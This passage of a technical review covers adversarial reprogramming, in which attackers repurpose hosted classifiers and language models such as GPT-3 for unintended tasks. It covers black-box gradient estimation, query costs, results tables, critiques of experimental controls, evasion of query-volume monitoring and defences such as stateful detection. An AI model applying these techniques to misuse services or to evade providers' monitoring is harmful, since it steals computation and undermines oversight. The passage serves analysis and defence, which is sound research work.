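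Neekhara and colleagues' algorithm has no separate baseline, but its rewards of +1 and −1 have a similar effect. They are equivalent to rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of 0.5 and a doubled step size. In the example, rewards of +1 and −1 give a standard deviation 1.3 times the average estimate, while rewards of 1 and 0 would give one three times the average.

Diao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models*, use the same kind of estimator to choose prompt words for hosted language models. They found that the plain version was too noisy to converge easily. Their version draws $I$ prompts $T_1,\dots,T_I$, measures the loss $L$ of each one, and subtracts the average loss $\bar L$:

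$$g=\frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{k=1}^{I}\big(L(T_k)-\bar L\big)\,\nabla\log P(T_k)$$

The sum is divided by $I-1$ because each prompt's own loss is part of the average. The drawback of this baseline is that every update needs several queries for the same input.

### Long strings and large vocabularies

A black-box attacker gets one reward for the whole string, whereas a white-box attacker gets a separate gradient value for every candidate word at every position from one backward pass. REINFORCE applies the single reward equally to all positions. If one good word produced the right label, the other words in the string are credited too, and the attacker needs many more samples to tell which word was responsible.

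Estimating the gradient this way takes more strings as the program gets longer. Suppose the victim returns the right label whenever more than half of the positions contain a good word, and the program picks a good or a bad word at each position with equal probability. Every estimate for a good word's score is then either +0.5 or −0.5. With one position, the estimate is always +0.5, so a single string gives the exact gradient. With 11 positions, the attacker has to average about 16 strings before the standard deviation of the average falls to the size of the gradient. With 101 positions, the attacker needs about 157.

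A large vocabulary causes a different problem, because the program cannot learn that a word is good until it has drawn it. If only one word in 10,000 works at some position and all are equally likely, the program finds it after 10,000 draws on average. Neekhara and colleagues limited the vocabulary for the film-review classifier to 1,000 frequent words. This reduces the average to 1,000 draws if the good word is among them, but it may exclude rare words that point strongly to one label. When success depends on two specific words together, their probabilities multiply, so the chance of drawing both from the question classifier's 1,205 words is about one in 1.45 million.

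Diao and colleagues encountered both problems. They kept their list of candidate words and phrases between 50 and 200 entries because larger lists made training unstable and sometimes caused it to diverge. They also tried prompts of 10, 25, 50 and 75 tokens. Performance mostly peaked at 50, and the 75-token prompts matched that performance only when allowed more queries.

Neekhara and colleagues write that REINFORCE worked only when its settings were carefully tuned, and suggest that better reinforcement learning methods for generating sequences would make training more stable. The black-box attack was less accurate than the white-box attack in all their experiments. Tuning is also a greater burden for a black-box attacker than for someone with the weights, because every failed run uses up queries.

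### Millions of queries

Neekhara and colleagues do not report how many queries the attack used, but their settings allow an estimate. Their supplement gives the same default of 500 passes through the training data as for the white-box attack. If the attacker sends one string per example in each pass, the totals are:

| New task | Training examples | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Surnames, 5 languages | 3,632 | 1.8 million |
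| Questions | 4,361 | 2.2 million |
| Arabic tweets | 1,600 | 0.8 million |

Drawing several strings per example would multiply these numbers, and validation and tuning would add to them. But the best program may have appeared well before the last pass, in which case an attacker could have stopped earlier.

One commercial image service charged $2 per thousand queries in a 2020 experiment. At that price, 500 passes cost $1 per training example, and the surname program would cost about $3,600. The attacker already has the labelled surnames and could train a small classifier on them without any queries. For tasks this small, the black-box attack makes little sense as a way of stealing computation. An owner who counts queries would also have a good chance of noticing the attack.

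### Estimating gradients from scores

The $2 price comes from *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, in which Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020) reprogrammed commercial image classifiers. They state that the attack on text assumed white-box access, although the 2019 published version of the text paper includes the REINFORCE attack. In their image setting, the attacker has more information, because the service returns a confidence score for every label.

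They use the same frame of trainable pixels as the original image attack, but estimate its gradient numerically, a technique called zeroth-order optimisation. The attacker measures the loss $f$ with the current frame $W$, moves the frame a small distance $\beta$ in a random direction $U_j$, and measures the loss again. Averaging over $q$ directions gives

$$\bar g=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} d\,\frac{f(W+\beta U_j)-f(W)}{\beta}\,U_j,$$

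where $d$ is the number of trainable values. Each image in a batch needs $q+1$ queries per update, so training costs (updates) × (batch size) × ($q+1$) queries.

One of the new tasks was to recognise autism from images that show how activity in different brain regions is correlated. Always guessing the larger group would give about 51 per cent accuracy. On a ResNet 50 that Tsai and colleagues ran themselves, the black-box program reached 70.33 per cent and the white-box program 72.99 per cent. They then attacked Clarifai's content-moderation service, which labels pictures as safe or as containing things like drugs or gore. The program they trained for that service reached 67.32 per cent on the autism task after about 23,800 queries, which cost $23.04.

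The effect of $q$ is clearest on a traffic-sign classifier hosted by Microsoft:

| Directions per estimate | Queries | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,860 | $3.72 | 48.15% |
| 5 | 5,580 | $11.16 | 62.34% |
| 10 | 10,230 | $20.46 | 67.80% |

These counts match a single pass over the 930 training images. With one direction, the program did no better than guessing. More queries do not always keep accuracy high. *Fairness Reprogramming* (2022), which trains input additions that make a classifier's decisions fairer, used 30 queries per estimate in its black-box test. Fairness still improved, but accuracy fell sharply.

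Numerical gradients would not help an attacker who sees only a text classifier's labels, because a small change in $\theta$ usually leaves the string, and therefore the measured loss, unchanged.

### Prompts for hosted language models

Diao and colleagues needed far fewer queries for text than the estimates above, limiting their RoBERTa-large experiments to 8,000 calls. But their problem is much smaller. They learn 5,000 probabilities, one for each of 100 candidate tokens at each of 50 prompt positions, while the surname program has 397,650 numbers. They put the same prompt in front of every input and leave the input itself in English. They also compute the loss from the model's predictions, which can be more informative than a right-or-wrong reward.

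They tested four sizes of GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only as a hosted service, on eleven classification datasets with few training examples. The table compares their prompts with hand-written ones and with OpenAI's paid fine-tuning, which retrains the model on the user's data. Scores are averages over the datasets, and costs include training and use.

| Model | Hand-written prompt | Learned prompt | Fine-tuning |
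|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage (smaller) | 35.6 ($0.6) | 43.0 ($4.0) | 40.7 ($8.5) |
| Davinci (largest) | 44.0 ($25.0) | 55.0 ($161.5) | 57.2 ($423.2) |

The learned prompts are as meaningless as the strings that the vocabulary remapping produces. One of them begins "as time game second family group".

More recent methods for hosted models mostly search over whole, readable prompts. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) divides them into two families. Methods such as APE and OPRO repeatedly propose prompts, score them on held-out data and keep the best. Others, such as ProTeGi and PromptAgent, use written criticism of the model's mistakes to decide what to change, which provides more information than a score. Searching over readable prompts works because a language model can follow a description of the new task. An attacker repurposing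 a classifier with six fixed labels still has to find suitable inputs by optimisation, because the classifier can't follow such a description.

### Querying the service once per image

*Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* avoids estimating the service's gradients altogether. The method, called AReS, applies only to images and needs the service to return probabilities. It has three steps:

1. Send each training image to the service once and store the probabilities it returns.
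2. Take a freely available image network, keep its weights frozen, and train one new linear layer on top so that its outputs match the stored probabilities. The paper calls this priming.
3. Reprogram this local model with ordinary gradient descent, and use it for all new images.

The paper compares AReS with BAR, the method of Tsai and colleagues, and BlackVIP, a later zeroth-order method. The main test used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, as the service, and ten datasets with 16 training images per class. "Zero-shot" means querying the service without any adaptation. The call counts include calls for both training and testing.

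| Method | Average accuracy | Calls to the service |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 57.2% | 0.12 million |
| BAR | 61.4% | 612.84 million |
| BlackVIP | 62.9% | 754.20 million |
| AReS | 65.4% | 0.02 million |

AReS made over 99.99 per cent fewer calls than either of the other two methods, but the size of that saving depends on how long those methods trained. BAR averaged 61 million calls per dataset in this comparison, whereas Tsai and colleagues reprogrammed Clarifai's service for one task with about 24,000.

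AReS classified satellite photographs with 87.2 per cent accuracy on GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, for $0.30. Zero-shot accuracy was 59.4 per cent. The two zeroth-order methods stayed within one percentage point of that and cost $72 and $101. The paper attributes their failure to GPT-4o's low sensitivity to small changes in the image.

Much of the accuracy comes from the local network. On the same satellite photographs, a local network trained without any calls to a service reached 80.1 per cent accuracy, and AReS with CLIP as the service reached 85.7 per cent, so the service's answers added 5.6 points. On two of the ten datasets, AReS did much worse than using CLIP directly, scoring 68.8 per cent against CLIP's 85.9 on food and 43.2 against 65.2 on car models.

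AReS also runs the new task on the attacker's own machine instead of on the service, so the attacker gains some of the service's knowledge but none of its computing power. Carrying the method over to text would be harder, because a photograph of a flower is already a valid input for any image classifier, while a surname may contain no token in a question classifier's vocabulary. The attacker would first have to collect the victim's labels for ordinary questions, train a local copy on them, and then train the vocabulary remapping on the copy with Gumbel-Softmax. The resulting strings would work on the real victim only if the copy responded to meaningless word sequences as the victim does, which it is unlikely to learn from ordinary questions.

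## What the experiments showed about repurposed text classifiers

Neekhara and colleagues tested the vocabulary remapping on three kinds of victim: an LSTM, a bidirectional LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN). For each kind they tried five pairs of original and new tasks, which makes fifteen experiments. Every program used a window of five tokens. The datasets differ a great deal in size:

| Dataset | Classes | Training examples | Test examples | Used as |
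|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames, 18 languages | 18 | 115,028 | 28,758 | Original task |
| Film reviews | 2 | 25,000 | 25,000 | Original task |
| Questions | 6 | 4,361 | 1,091 | Original and new task |
| Surnames, 5 languages | 5 | 3,632 | 909 | New task |
| Arabic tweets | 2 | 1,600 | 400 | New task |

On their original tasks, the victims had test accuracies of about 98 per cent for surnames from 18 languages, 97 to 98 per cent for questions and 87 to 90 per cent for film reviews. The next table gives the accuracy on the new task, in per cent. For the "untrained victim" column, Neekhara and colleagues ran the white-box attack on a network with random weights. The last column shows the accuracy of a network of the same design that they trained directly on the new task.

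| Victim | Original task → new task | White-box | Black-box | Untrained victim | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Questions → surnames | 97.03 | 80.96 | 44.33 | 99.88 |
| LSTM | Questions → tweets | 87.50 | 73.50 | 50.00 | 87.25 |
| LSTM | Surnames → questions | 95.23 | 68.56 | 28.23 | 96.70 |
| LSTM | Surnames → tweets | 84.75 | 83.00 | 51.50 | 87.25 |
| LSTM | Film reviews → tweets | 88.25 | 80.75 | 50.50 | 87.25 |
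| Bidirectional LSTM | Questions → surnames | 99.66 | 93.51 | 63.14 | 99.88 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | Questions → tweets | 83.50 | 81.75 | 70.00 | 88.75 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | Surnames → questions | 97.15 | 94.96 | 80.01 | 98.25 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | Surnames → tweets | 84.25 | 78.75 | 69.25 | 88.75 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | Film reviews → tweets | 86.75 | 83.25 | 84.00 | 88.75 |
| CNN | Questions → surnames | 99.22 | 88.90 | 93.06 | 99.77 |
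| CNN | Questions → tweets | 87.25 | 82.25 | 76.25 | 88.00 |
| CNN | Surnames → questions | 97.61 | 71.03 | 33.45 | 98.07 |
| CNN | Surnames → tweets | 86.50 | 80.75 | 60.00 | 88.00 |
| CNN | Film reviews → tweets | 87.00 | 84.00 | 84.25 | 88.00 |

The attack worked on every victim when it used gradients. Its accuracy was at least 95 per cent on surnames and questions and at least 83 per cent on tweets. The black-box attack was less accurate each time, by 1.75 to 26.67 percentage points. The smallest and largest gaps both involved an LSTM trained on surnames, so the kind of victim doesn't explain the spread. On questions, the black-box attack reached 94.96 per cent accuracy with a bidirectional LSTM and 68.56 per cent with an ordinary one. REINFORCE needed careful tuning in these experiments, and some of the low scores may reflect poor settings more than a limit of the method.

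### How far to trust the scores

Two of the three new tasks may be easier than they look. Judging by the printed strings, the questions probably contained codes that give away their class. The surname scores are also suspiciously high, since 99.88 per cent means one error in 909 names. The surnames come from a 2017 PyTorch tutorial by Robertson, which lists about 20,000 names in 18 languages, but Neekhara and colleagues count 143,786 examples, about seven per name. If the extra examples are copies and the data was split randomly into training and test sets, almost every test name also appears in the training data, and a program could do well by memorising names.

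The tweets have neither problem, but the test set contains only 400. At an accuracy of 88 per cent, the standard error (the typical chance variation from the choice of test examples) is about 1.6 points, so many of the differences between the nine white-box results on tweets are too small to interpret. For example, victims trained on film reviews averaged 87.3 per cent, those trained on questions 86.1 and those trained on surnames 85.2. This order would fit with victims that already classify reviews as positive or negative having a head start on doing the same for tweets, but differences of one or two points can't establish that.

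### Trained and untrained victims

In all fifteen experiments, the white-box attack did better on the trained victim than on the untrained one, often by a wide margin. The surname LSTM classified questions with 95.23 per cent accuracy after its original training and 28.23 per cent before it. Always guessing the most common class would give about 23 per cent. Neekhara and colleagues infer that the features a classifier learns during its original training are important for repurposing it. They also mention an alternative explanation that Elsayed and colleagues gave for images, which is that poorly scaled random weights may make the program hard to train.

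The untrained LSTMs seem to have failed because they lost almost everything they had stored about the input before classifying it. All three scored between 50 and 51.5 per cent on tweets, where guessing gives 50, and the 44.33 per cent on surnames is close to the accuracy of always answering "Dutch". These LSTMs classified each input from their state after the last token, and short inputs end in filler tokens. With common starting weights, an LSTM keeps roughly half of its running state at each step, so after 30 filler tokens about a billionth of what it had stored about a tweet would remain.

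One half of a bidirectional LSTM reads from right to left and finishes on the tweet. The untrained bidirectional networks scored between 69 and 84 per cent on tweets, which fits this explanation. Training may therefore have mostly taught the ordinary LSTMs to remember, which is useful for any task, rather than giving them knowledge about questions or films. Forgetting doesn't explain every failure, though, because an untrained CNN reached only 33.45 per cent on questions, and a CNN has no running state to lose.

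Several untrained victims worked well. The untrained CNN with the question classifier's vocabulary sorted surnames with 93.06 per cent accuracy, getting 38 more of the 909 names right than the black-box attack on the trained CNN. With the film-review vocabulary, two untrained victims reached 84.00 and 84.25 per cent on tweets, beating the black-box attack on their trained versions by three tweets and one tweet. These comparisons change both the victim and the training method, so they mainly show how much accuracy the black-box attacker loses without gradients. It is fairer to compare white-box attacks on both victims, and in the two film-review cases the trained victim was ahead by 2.75 points, or 11 tweets. The standard error of such a difference is about 2.5 points if the two results are treated as independent, so training on 25,000 film reviews made little measurable difference.

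The program may have done the classifying itself in those cases. It could map all positive Arabic words to one English word and all negative ones to another, chosen to have opposite effects on the victim's output. The victim would then only have to detect which of the two words was more common, and a random network can do that reasonably well.

To check how much a simple model can do, Neekhara and colleagues also trained a one-layer CNN with filters five tokens wide. It performs the same kind of computation as the program but scored lower, which suggests that the victim contributes something. However, the lower score could also reflect the CNN's size, because the program may be much larger. With the paper's usual 100 filters and embeddings of 100 numbers, a one-layer CNN for surnames would have about 57,000 weights, while the program has 397,650. For tweets sent to the film-review classifier,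 the program is hundreds of times as large as the CNN.

A better control would keep the program unchanged and replace the victim with a trivial model, such as an average over positions followed by one linear layer. If this model performed as well as the victim, the victim would be unnecessary. A second control would shuffle the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their scale but destroys what the network learned. If the trained victim outperformed both controls, over several random starts and on more than 400 tweets, that would be good evidence that the attack relies on the victim's learned features. The 2019 paper includes neither control, but its authors later ran the first one in experiments on image classifiers.

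### Text tasks on image classifiers

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, turned classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs into classifiers of text and DNA. Their program gives each token of the new task its own small square of trainable pixels and lays the squares out in reading order. A 384 by 384 pixel image holds 576 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Shorter texts get larger squares, which worked better in early tests.

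The new task's tokens are still discrete, but the victim's input here is an image, so gradients flow directly to the pixel values and Gumbel-Softmax isn't needed. Discrete tokens cause difficulty only when the program has to output them.

The label map assigns ten ImageNet labels to each new class and uses the highest score among the ten as the class's score. After training, the attacker therefore needs only the victim's top label. If the new task has more classes than the victim has labels, the attacker can instead train a linear layer on the victim's probabilities. With one victim, this method sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories with 96.34 per cent accuracy, using the probabilities of only three ImageNet labels.

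The no-victim control averages the program's token embeddings and applies a trained linear layer. The table compares it with two of the four victims, in per cent. ResNet-50 and Inception V3 are convolutional networks. The last column gives the better result of a bidirectional LSTM and a CNN trained from scratch on the new task.

| New task | No victim | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, untrained | Inception V3 | Trained from scratch |
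|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 topics | 91.39 | 89.88 | 82.37 | 89.78 | 92.09 |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 categories | 97.01 | 96.31 | 30.12 | 95.70 | 98.09 |
| Splice junctions in DNA, 3 classes | 50.41 | 94.48 | 48.57 | 95.10 | 93.26 |
| DNA wrapped around H3 proteins, yes or no | 75.12 | 78.16 | 73.00 | 80.29 | 86.84 |

On the two text tasks in the table, removing the victim improved accuracy. The control, which has no victim, also beat a third victim, EfficientNet-B4, on both tasks. Only the Vision Transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, beat the control, scoring 91.59 per cent on news and 97.62 per cent on encyclopedia entries. Its lead on news is about 15 articles out of 7,600, which is within chance variation. Its lead on encyclopedia entries, 0.61 points over 70,000 examples, is real but small.

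The table also shows why an untrained victim is a poor substitute for this control. Reprogramming an untrained ResNet-50 gave 30.12 per cent on encyclopedia entries, and reprogramming the trained one gave 96.31. The task can be done without a victim, so the gap shows that the random network obstructed the program, not that the task depends on the victim's training. The low scores of the untrained text classifiers in 2019 may have the same cause, particularly on tweets, where a few positive or negative words can be enough to determine the label.

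The DNA results are more favourable to reprogramming. Neekhara and colleagues argue that topic and sentiment tasks depend on keywords, which the adversarial program can pick out without the victim network, whereas DNA tasks need that network because they depend on the order of the bases. Accuracy on splice junctions fell to 50.41 per cent without a victim network, and the reprogrammed networks did slightly better than those trained from scratch.

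However, this control averages over positions, which discards the order of the bases before the linear layer. Any junction in this dataset sits at the centre of the 60 bases, so a linear layer that kept each base's position would have a far better chance of classifying the sequence correctly. An untrained Inception V3 also reached 91.22 per cent, against 95.10 for the trained one. Much of this task evidently requires a network that preserves position rather than one trained on photographs. On the H3 task, the trained convolutional victims scored three to five points above the control's 75.12 per cent. Inception V3 fell to 64.20 per cent without training, so its learned features probably helped there, although a network trained from scratch was still more accurate.

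In *Cross-Domain Adversarial Reprogramming of a Recurrent Neural Network*, Proca, Banburski and Poggio (2020) tried the opposite direction, repurposing a recurrent text classifier to classify images. They published the work as a one-page abstract without accuracies, so it provides little evidence of how well this works. They chose a recurrent network because such networks are Turing universal, so with suitable weights they can in principle carry out any computation. But a reprogrammer has to use the victim network's existing weights, and universality doesn't guarantee that a particular trained network can be repurposed for a new task.

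### Does the attack pay?

In thirteen of the fifteen text experiments, a network trained directly on the new task was more accurate than the white-box attack on a victim network of the same design. The two exceptions were LSTMs classifying tweets, where the attack classified one more tweet correctly in one case and four more in the other, out of 400. The best directly trained networks reached 99.88 per cent accuracy on surnames, 98.25 on questions and 88.75 on tweets. Both methods need the same labelled examples, so training a small classifier is simpler and gives a slightly better result.

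The attacker can save computation when running the classifier afterwards. In the image experiments, the attacker only had to convert each sequence of tokens into a picture. For a sequence of 500 tokens, this took 7.9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 161.5 for a bidirectional LSTM and 383.2 for a CNN. Those figures leave out the image classifier, which has between 19 and 87 million weights and needs far more computation than the small text classifier it replaces. The total amount of computation therefore goes up, but someone else pays to run the image classifier.

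The tasks in these experiments cost very little to run. An LSTM with 256 hidden units runs on any laptop, without a network connection or an account that a provider could close. A black-box attacker would also have to recover the cost of the training queries. Neekhara and colleagues speculate that reprogramming recurrent networks could lead to more ambitious uses, such as mining cryptocurrency. Their experiments don't support this, because mining requires exact arithmetic and each query to the question classifier returns one of six labels.

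Defenders of reprogramming reply that combining a large victim model with a small program helps most when labelled data is scarce. The 2019 experiments don't test this, since the smallest training set had 1,600 examples and the programs were large. Evidence from other work is mixed. The peptide results weakly support the claim, while learned prompts for GPT-3 performed nearly as well as paid fine-tuning, or better, and cost less.

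Those prompts also illustrate a second reply, that the best models are now too large to retrain cheaply and many are available only as a service. Ye and colleagues argue in their survey that the number of values trained in reprogramming depends mainly on the size of the task's inputs and outputs, and hardly on the size of the model.

This argument applies better to short prompts than to the vocabulary remapping, which needs a column for every token in the victim model's vocabulary. If the victim were a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary, training the program for the Arabic tweets would mean fitting about 240 million parameters to 1,600 examples.

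### Models that take instructions

There is little reason for the remapping when a model can follow instructions in plain language. A user can ask which language the surname "Henriques" comes from without labelled examples, training or a label map, and the answer isn't limited to a few labels that someone else chose.

A question classifier has one purpose, so its owner can regard any other use as abuse. But the owner of a general assistant sells the ability to do new tasks, so a new task is no longer a sign of an attack, and the owner has to decide which tasks to refuse. Elsayed and colleagues listed turning AI assistants into spies or spam bots among the possible harms of reprogramming. With a model that takes instructions, an attacker would start by asking for the task, and would need optimised text only if the model refused.

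People can still steal computation from an assistant that is free to use but intended for a narrow purpose. For example, visitors might use a shop's customer-service chatbot to write code at the shop's expense. They would do this with an ordinary request, though, and the shop could address it by limiting topics or usage.

### What a provider could notice

The vocabulary remapping produces strings that are easy to tell from normal text, such as "white sport substance animal All off" sent to a question classifier. Their constant length and repeated filler words would also stand out. A provider could score each query with a language model and flag those that no person would plausibly write, or count how often the same unusual words recur.

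Making the strings look more natural would be difficult with this program, because it draws each word independently and cannot make neighbouring words agree. An attacker can hide an image program more easily. In the cross-modal experiments, a program added to an ordinary photograph could change each pixel by at most a tenth of its range. The Vision Transformer still classified news articles with 86.49 per cent accuracy, down from 91.59, and encyclopedia entries with 92.79, down from 97.62.

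High query volume is another sign of reprogramming, at least while a black-box attacker is training and keeps sending new versions of the same few thousand examples. An attacker who trains on a public copy of the victim's weights queries the victim only when using the finished program.

*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) tests a defence on image classifiers that monitors the queries an attacker sends to train the program. The detector keeps a temporary record of each user's queries and flags users whose queries are too similar to each other. Reprogramming queries are similar because they all contain the program, which the attacker changes only slightly between attempts. A flagged attacker has to open another account to continue. The defence was highly effective against black-box reprogramming. According to the paper, it also remained effective when attackers reduced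 the number of queries by first training the program on a surrogate, a model of their own that resembles the victim, and then adjusting it on the real service.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test for text classifiers, although Neekhara and colleagues called for research on defences in 2019. A detector for text would need a different measure of similarity. While the program still spreads probability over several words, random draws can turn the same surname into strings that share few words, so a word-by-word comparison might miss the connection. A measure based on how often each word occurs across a user's whole history would probably work better.

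Another approach is to randomise the victim. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) counts reprogramming among the threats to fixed networks and proposes a network whose internal paths change at random, so that an attacker has no single victim to fit the program to. This could in principle work for a text classifier, but the provider would have to check how much accuracy legitimate users lose.

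## Why some models can be reprogrammed and others cannot

Zheng and colleagues tried to reprogram CWNet, a small convolutional network that recognised handwritten Chinese digits, to recognise the Arabic digits of MNIST. They trained the usual frame of pixels around each image, but however they tuned the training, the network labelled only 19.1 per cent of the digits correctly, even though both tasks involve ten classes of handwritten digits. AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, reached 90.1 per cent.

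The training data evidently mattered, because the network's design doesn't explain the gap. When Zheng and colleagues trained AlexNet itself on Chinese digits, reprogramming accuracy was only 21.8 per cent, about the same as the 20.5 per cent they got with random weights. The similarity between the two tasks did not help.

### How far a frame can lower the loss

Their explanation starts from the gradients. For each digit $i$, let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the frame, and let $g$ be the average of these gradients over all $n$ digits. For a small frame $\delta$, the average loss is approximately

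$$L(\delta)\approx L(0)+\sum_j \delta_j g_j,$$

with one term for each pixel $j$. Every pixel value has to lie between −1 and 1. The attacker can therefore minimise each term separately, by setting $\delta_j$ to −1 where $g_j$ is positive and to 1 where it is negative. Each term then equals $-|g_j|$, and the loss falls by

$$\sum_j |g_j|=\lVert g\rVert_1,$$

which is the L1 norm of the average gradient.

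A frame with more pixels has more terms in this sum. The terms are also larger if the digits agree on how each pixel should change. If brightening a pixel lowers the loss for half of the digits and raises it equally for the other half, the pixel's average gradient is zero and it contributes nothing. Zheng and colleagues measure this agreement with an alignment ratio:

$$r=\frac{\lVert g\rVert_1}{\frac1n\sum_i\lVert g_i\rVert_1}$$

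Suppose the frame has two pixels and two digits have the gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), which has an L1 norm of 2, and each gradient has an L1 norm of 3, so $r$ is 2/3.

Zheng and colleagues also write that orthogonal gradients are enough to make $r$ equal to 1, and that $r$ should therefore rise with the number of pixels. This is not true in general. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but they give an $r$ of 0.5. $r$ reaches 1 only if no pixel has gradients of opposite signs. For $n$ independent, normally distributed gradients, $r$ is about $1/\sqrt n$, however many pixels there are. A larger frame can lower the loss further, but it doesn't by itself align the gradients.

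### Fourteen reprogramming tasks

Zheng and colleagues then reprogrammed networks for fourteen tasks, using 5,000 images to train each program and 1,000 to test it. The table shows the twelve in which the new task was to recognise digits. All figures are in per cent.

| Victim trained on | New task | Network | Accuracy | $r$ before training the frame | $r$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 98.1 | 18.4 | 21.1 |
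| ImageNet | Chinese digits | AlexNet | 97.2 | 19.3 | 19.4 |
| ImageNet | Arabic digits | EfficientNet | 90.6 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| ImageNet | Arabic digits | AlexNet | 90.1 | 29.0 | 18.8 |
| Arabic digits | Chinese digits | AlexNet | 49.1 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Arabic digits | Chinese digits | CWNet | 45.3 | 16.4 | 13.6 |
| Chinese digits | Arabic digits | AlexNet | 21.8 | 92.1 | 5.3 |
| Chinese digits | Arabic digits | CWNet | 19.1 | 92.8 | 4.8 |
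| Nothing | Chinese digits | AlexNet | 28.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Nothing | Arabic digits | AlexNet | 20.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Nothing | Arabic digits | EfficientNet | 11.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Nothing | Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 9.0 | 6.9 | 5.7 |

In the other two tasks, ImageNet networks had to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, and AlexNet reached 46.0 per cent.

Across all fourteen tasks, accuracy has a correlation of 0.98 with alignment after training, but its correlation with alignment before training is not statistically significant. The lack of significance is due to the two networks trained on Chinese digits, the case that prompted the study. Their alignment before training was above 92 per cent, the highest in the table, yet reprogramming failed on both. Without them, the other ten rows have a correlation of about 0.87, so alignment before training is otherwise a fair guide to accuracy.

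Before training, the victims often gave nearly all the padded digits the same label, which probably explains the high alignment of those two networks. Almost every digit then has a gradient that points away from this label, so the gradients agree. Following them stops the network from always giving the same answer but doesn't enable it to tell a 3 from an 8.

Alignment measured after training is of little use for predicting success, because an attacker who has already trained the frame can test its accuracy directly. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* points out that the correlation at that stage is unsurprising and that it is unclear how anyone would use it for prediction. The value of $r$ is also hard to interpret. If training reached a minimum with no pixel at its limit, the average gradient would be zero, and so would $r$. A ratio of 20 per cent therefore suggests that many pixels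 are at their limits or that more training would have lowered the loss.

Frame size mattered less than the formula suggests. Shrinking the program from 224 to 64 pixels across left about a fifteenth as many pixels around an MNIST digit, but lowered AlexNet's accuracy only from 90.1 to 76.5 per cent. The smaller frames also show that $r$ doesn't determine accuracy. AlexNet reached 76.5 per cent accuracy with an alignment of 7.2 per cent after training, while the AlexNet trained on Arabic digits had a higher alignment of 9.1 per cent but an accuracy of 49.1 per cent.

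A deeper problem with the first-order account is that it assumes the loss changes almost linearly, even though the frame can use the full range of pixel values. Zheng and colleagues note that the approximation still holds for large changes if the classifier is close to linear, but a fixed frame can't reprogram a linear classifier. The formula may describe how training starts, but the final accuracy depends on curvature, which the formula leaves out.

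Zheng and colleagues also suggest, less formally, that reprogramming works best when the new task is simple and the victim model has learned a complicated function. A large network trained on a small, simple dataset may still learn a simple function, because many of its layers do nearly the same thing. The results in the table fit this suggestion, but they cover only a few kinds of training data, and ImageNet differs from the digit datasets in size, variety and number of classes all at once.

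### What would change for tokens

All fourteen victim models were image classifiers. For text, the attacker can use Gumbel-Softmax to get a gradient with respect to the program's scores $\theta$ instead of a frame. Unlike pixels, the scores have no fixed limits, so the attacker has to choose a limit. If no score may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the same argument shows that the loss falls by about $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$, where $g$ is now the average gradient of the loss with respect to the scores.

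Alignment is probably a weaker constraint for text than for images. A frame changes every image in the same way, but a vocabulary remapping changes each input according to its tokens. A surname without a "z" has no gradient for the rows of $\theta$ for "z", so it can't conflict there with surnames that contain one. Surnames can conflict only over symbols they share, including padding tokens. The approximation may be worse for text, though, because replacing one word with another can be a large change. Neekhara and colleagues did not measure alignment, so it is unknown whether it predicts anything for text.

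### How many examples the program needs

In *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, Ye and colleagues count the patterns of labels that the attacker's program and label map can produce, rather than analysing the victim's gradients. The program determines which patterns of victim labels are reachable, and the label map renames the labels in each pattern. The number of patterns limits how much worse a program can perform on new examples than on its training examples.

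Suppose the attacker has $n$ training examples. Let $R$ be the largest number of label patterns that the program can reach on any $2n$ inputs, and let $M$ be the largest number of ways in which the label map can rename one of them. The attacker picks the program and label map with the fewest training errors. With a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, their error rate on new inputs exceeds the lowest that any allowed combination could achieve by at most

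$$4\sqrt6\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln R+\ln M+\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}}.$$

If training does not find the minimum, the attacker has to add the difference between the value it reached and the minimum. The formula holds for any new task and any victim model that returns only labels.

A plain substitution table for surnames makes a convenient test. With 66 symbols and 1,205 possible words for each, there are $1{,}205^{66}$ tables. There can't be more reachable patterns than tables, so $\ln R$ is at most 66 × ln 1,205, or about 468. The label map is fixed, so $\ln M$ is zero. With 3,632 training surnames and $\alpha=0.05$, the bound is

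$$9.80\times\sqrt{\frac{468+3}{3{,}632}}\approx 3.5.$$

An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. The attacker would need more than 45,000 surnames to bring it below 1, and about 4.5 million to bring it to 0.1.

Much of the problem is the constant at the front of the bound. The standard textbook bound for choosing from a finite list of candidates gives about 0.51 for the same table. That is a poor guarantee too, since the chosen table could still make about 51 more errors per hundred surnames than the best one. The program with a five-letter window includes every substitution table as a special case, so it can produce at least as many patterns.

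Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the excess error. For a family of two-class tasks that they constructed, no learning method can avoid an excess error that grows with the square root of the sum of the two capacities divided by $n$. This matches the growth of the upper bound, but the constants differ by a factor of more than 150. The theory shows how the need for data grows as the program gets larger, but it is little help in working out how many surnames are enough.

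### Lost information and restricted label maps

More examples can't remove all of the error, because even the best available program may be a poor one. For a given program $g$, let $E_{\text{any}}(g)$ be the lowest error rate possible with any label map, and $E_{\text{allowed}}(g)$ the lowest with the maps that the attacker permits. If $E^*$ is the lowest error rate of any classifier on the new task, the error that remains with unlimited data is

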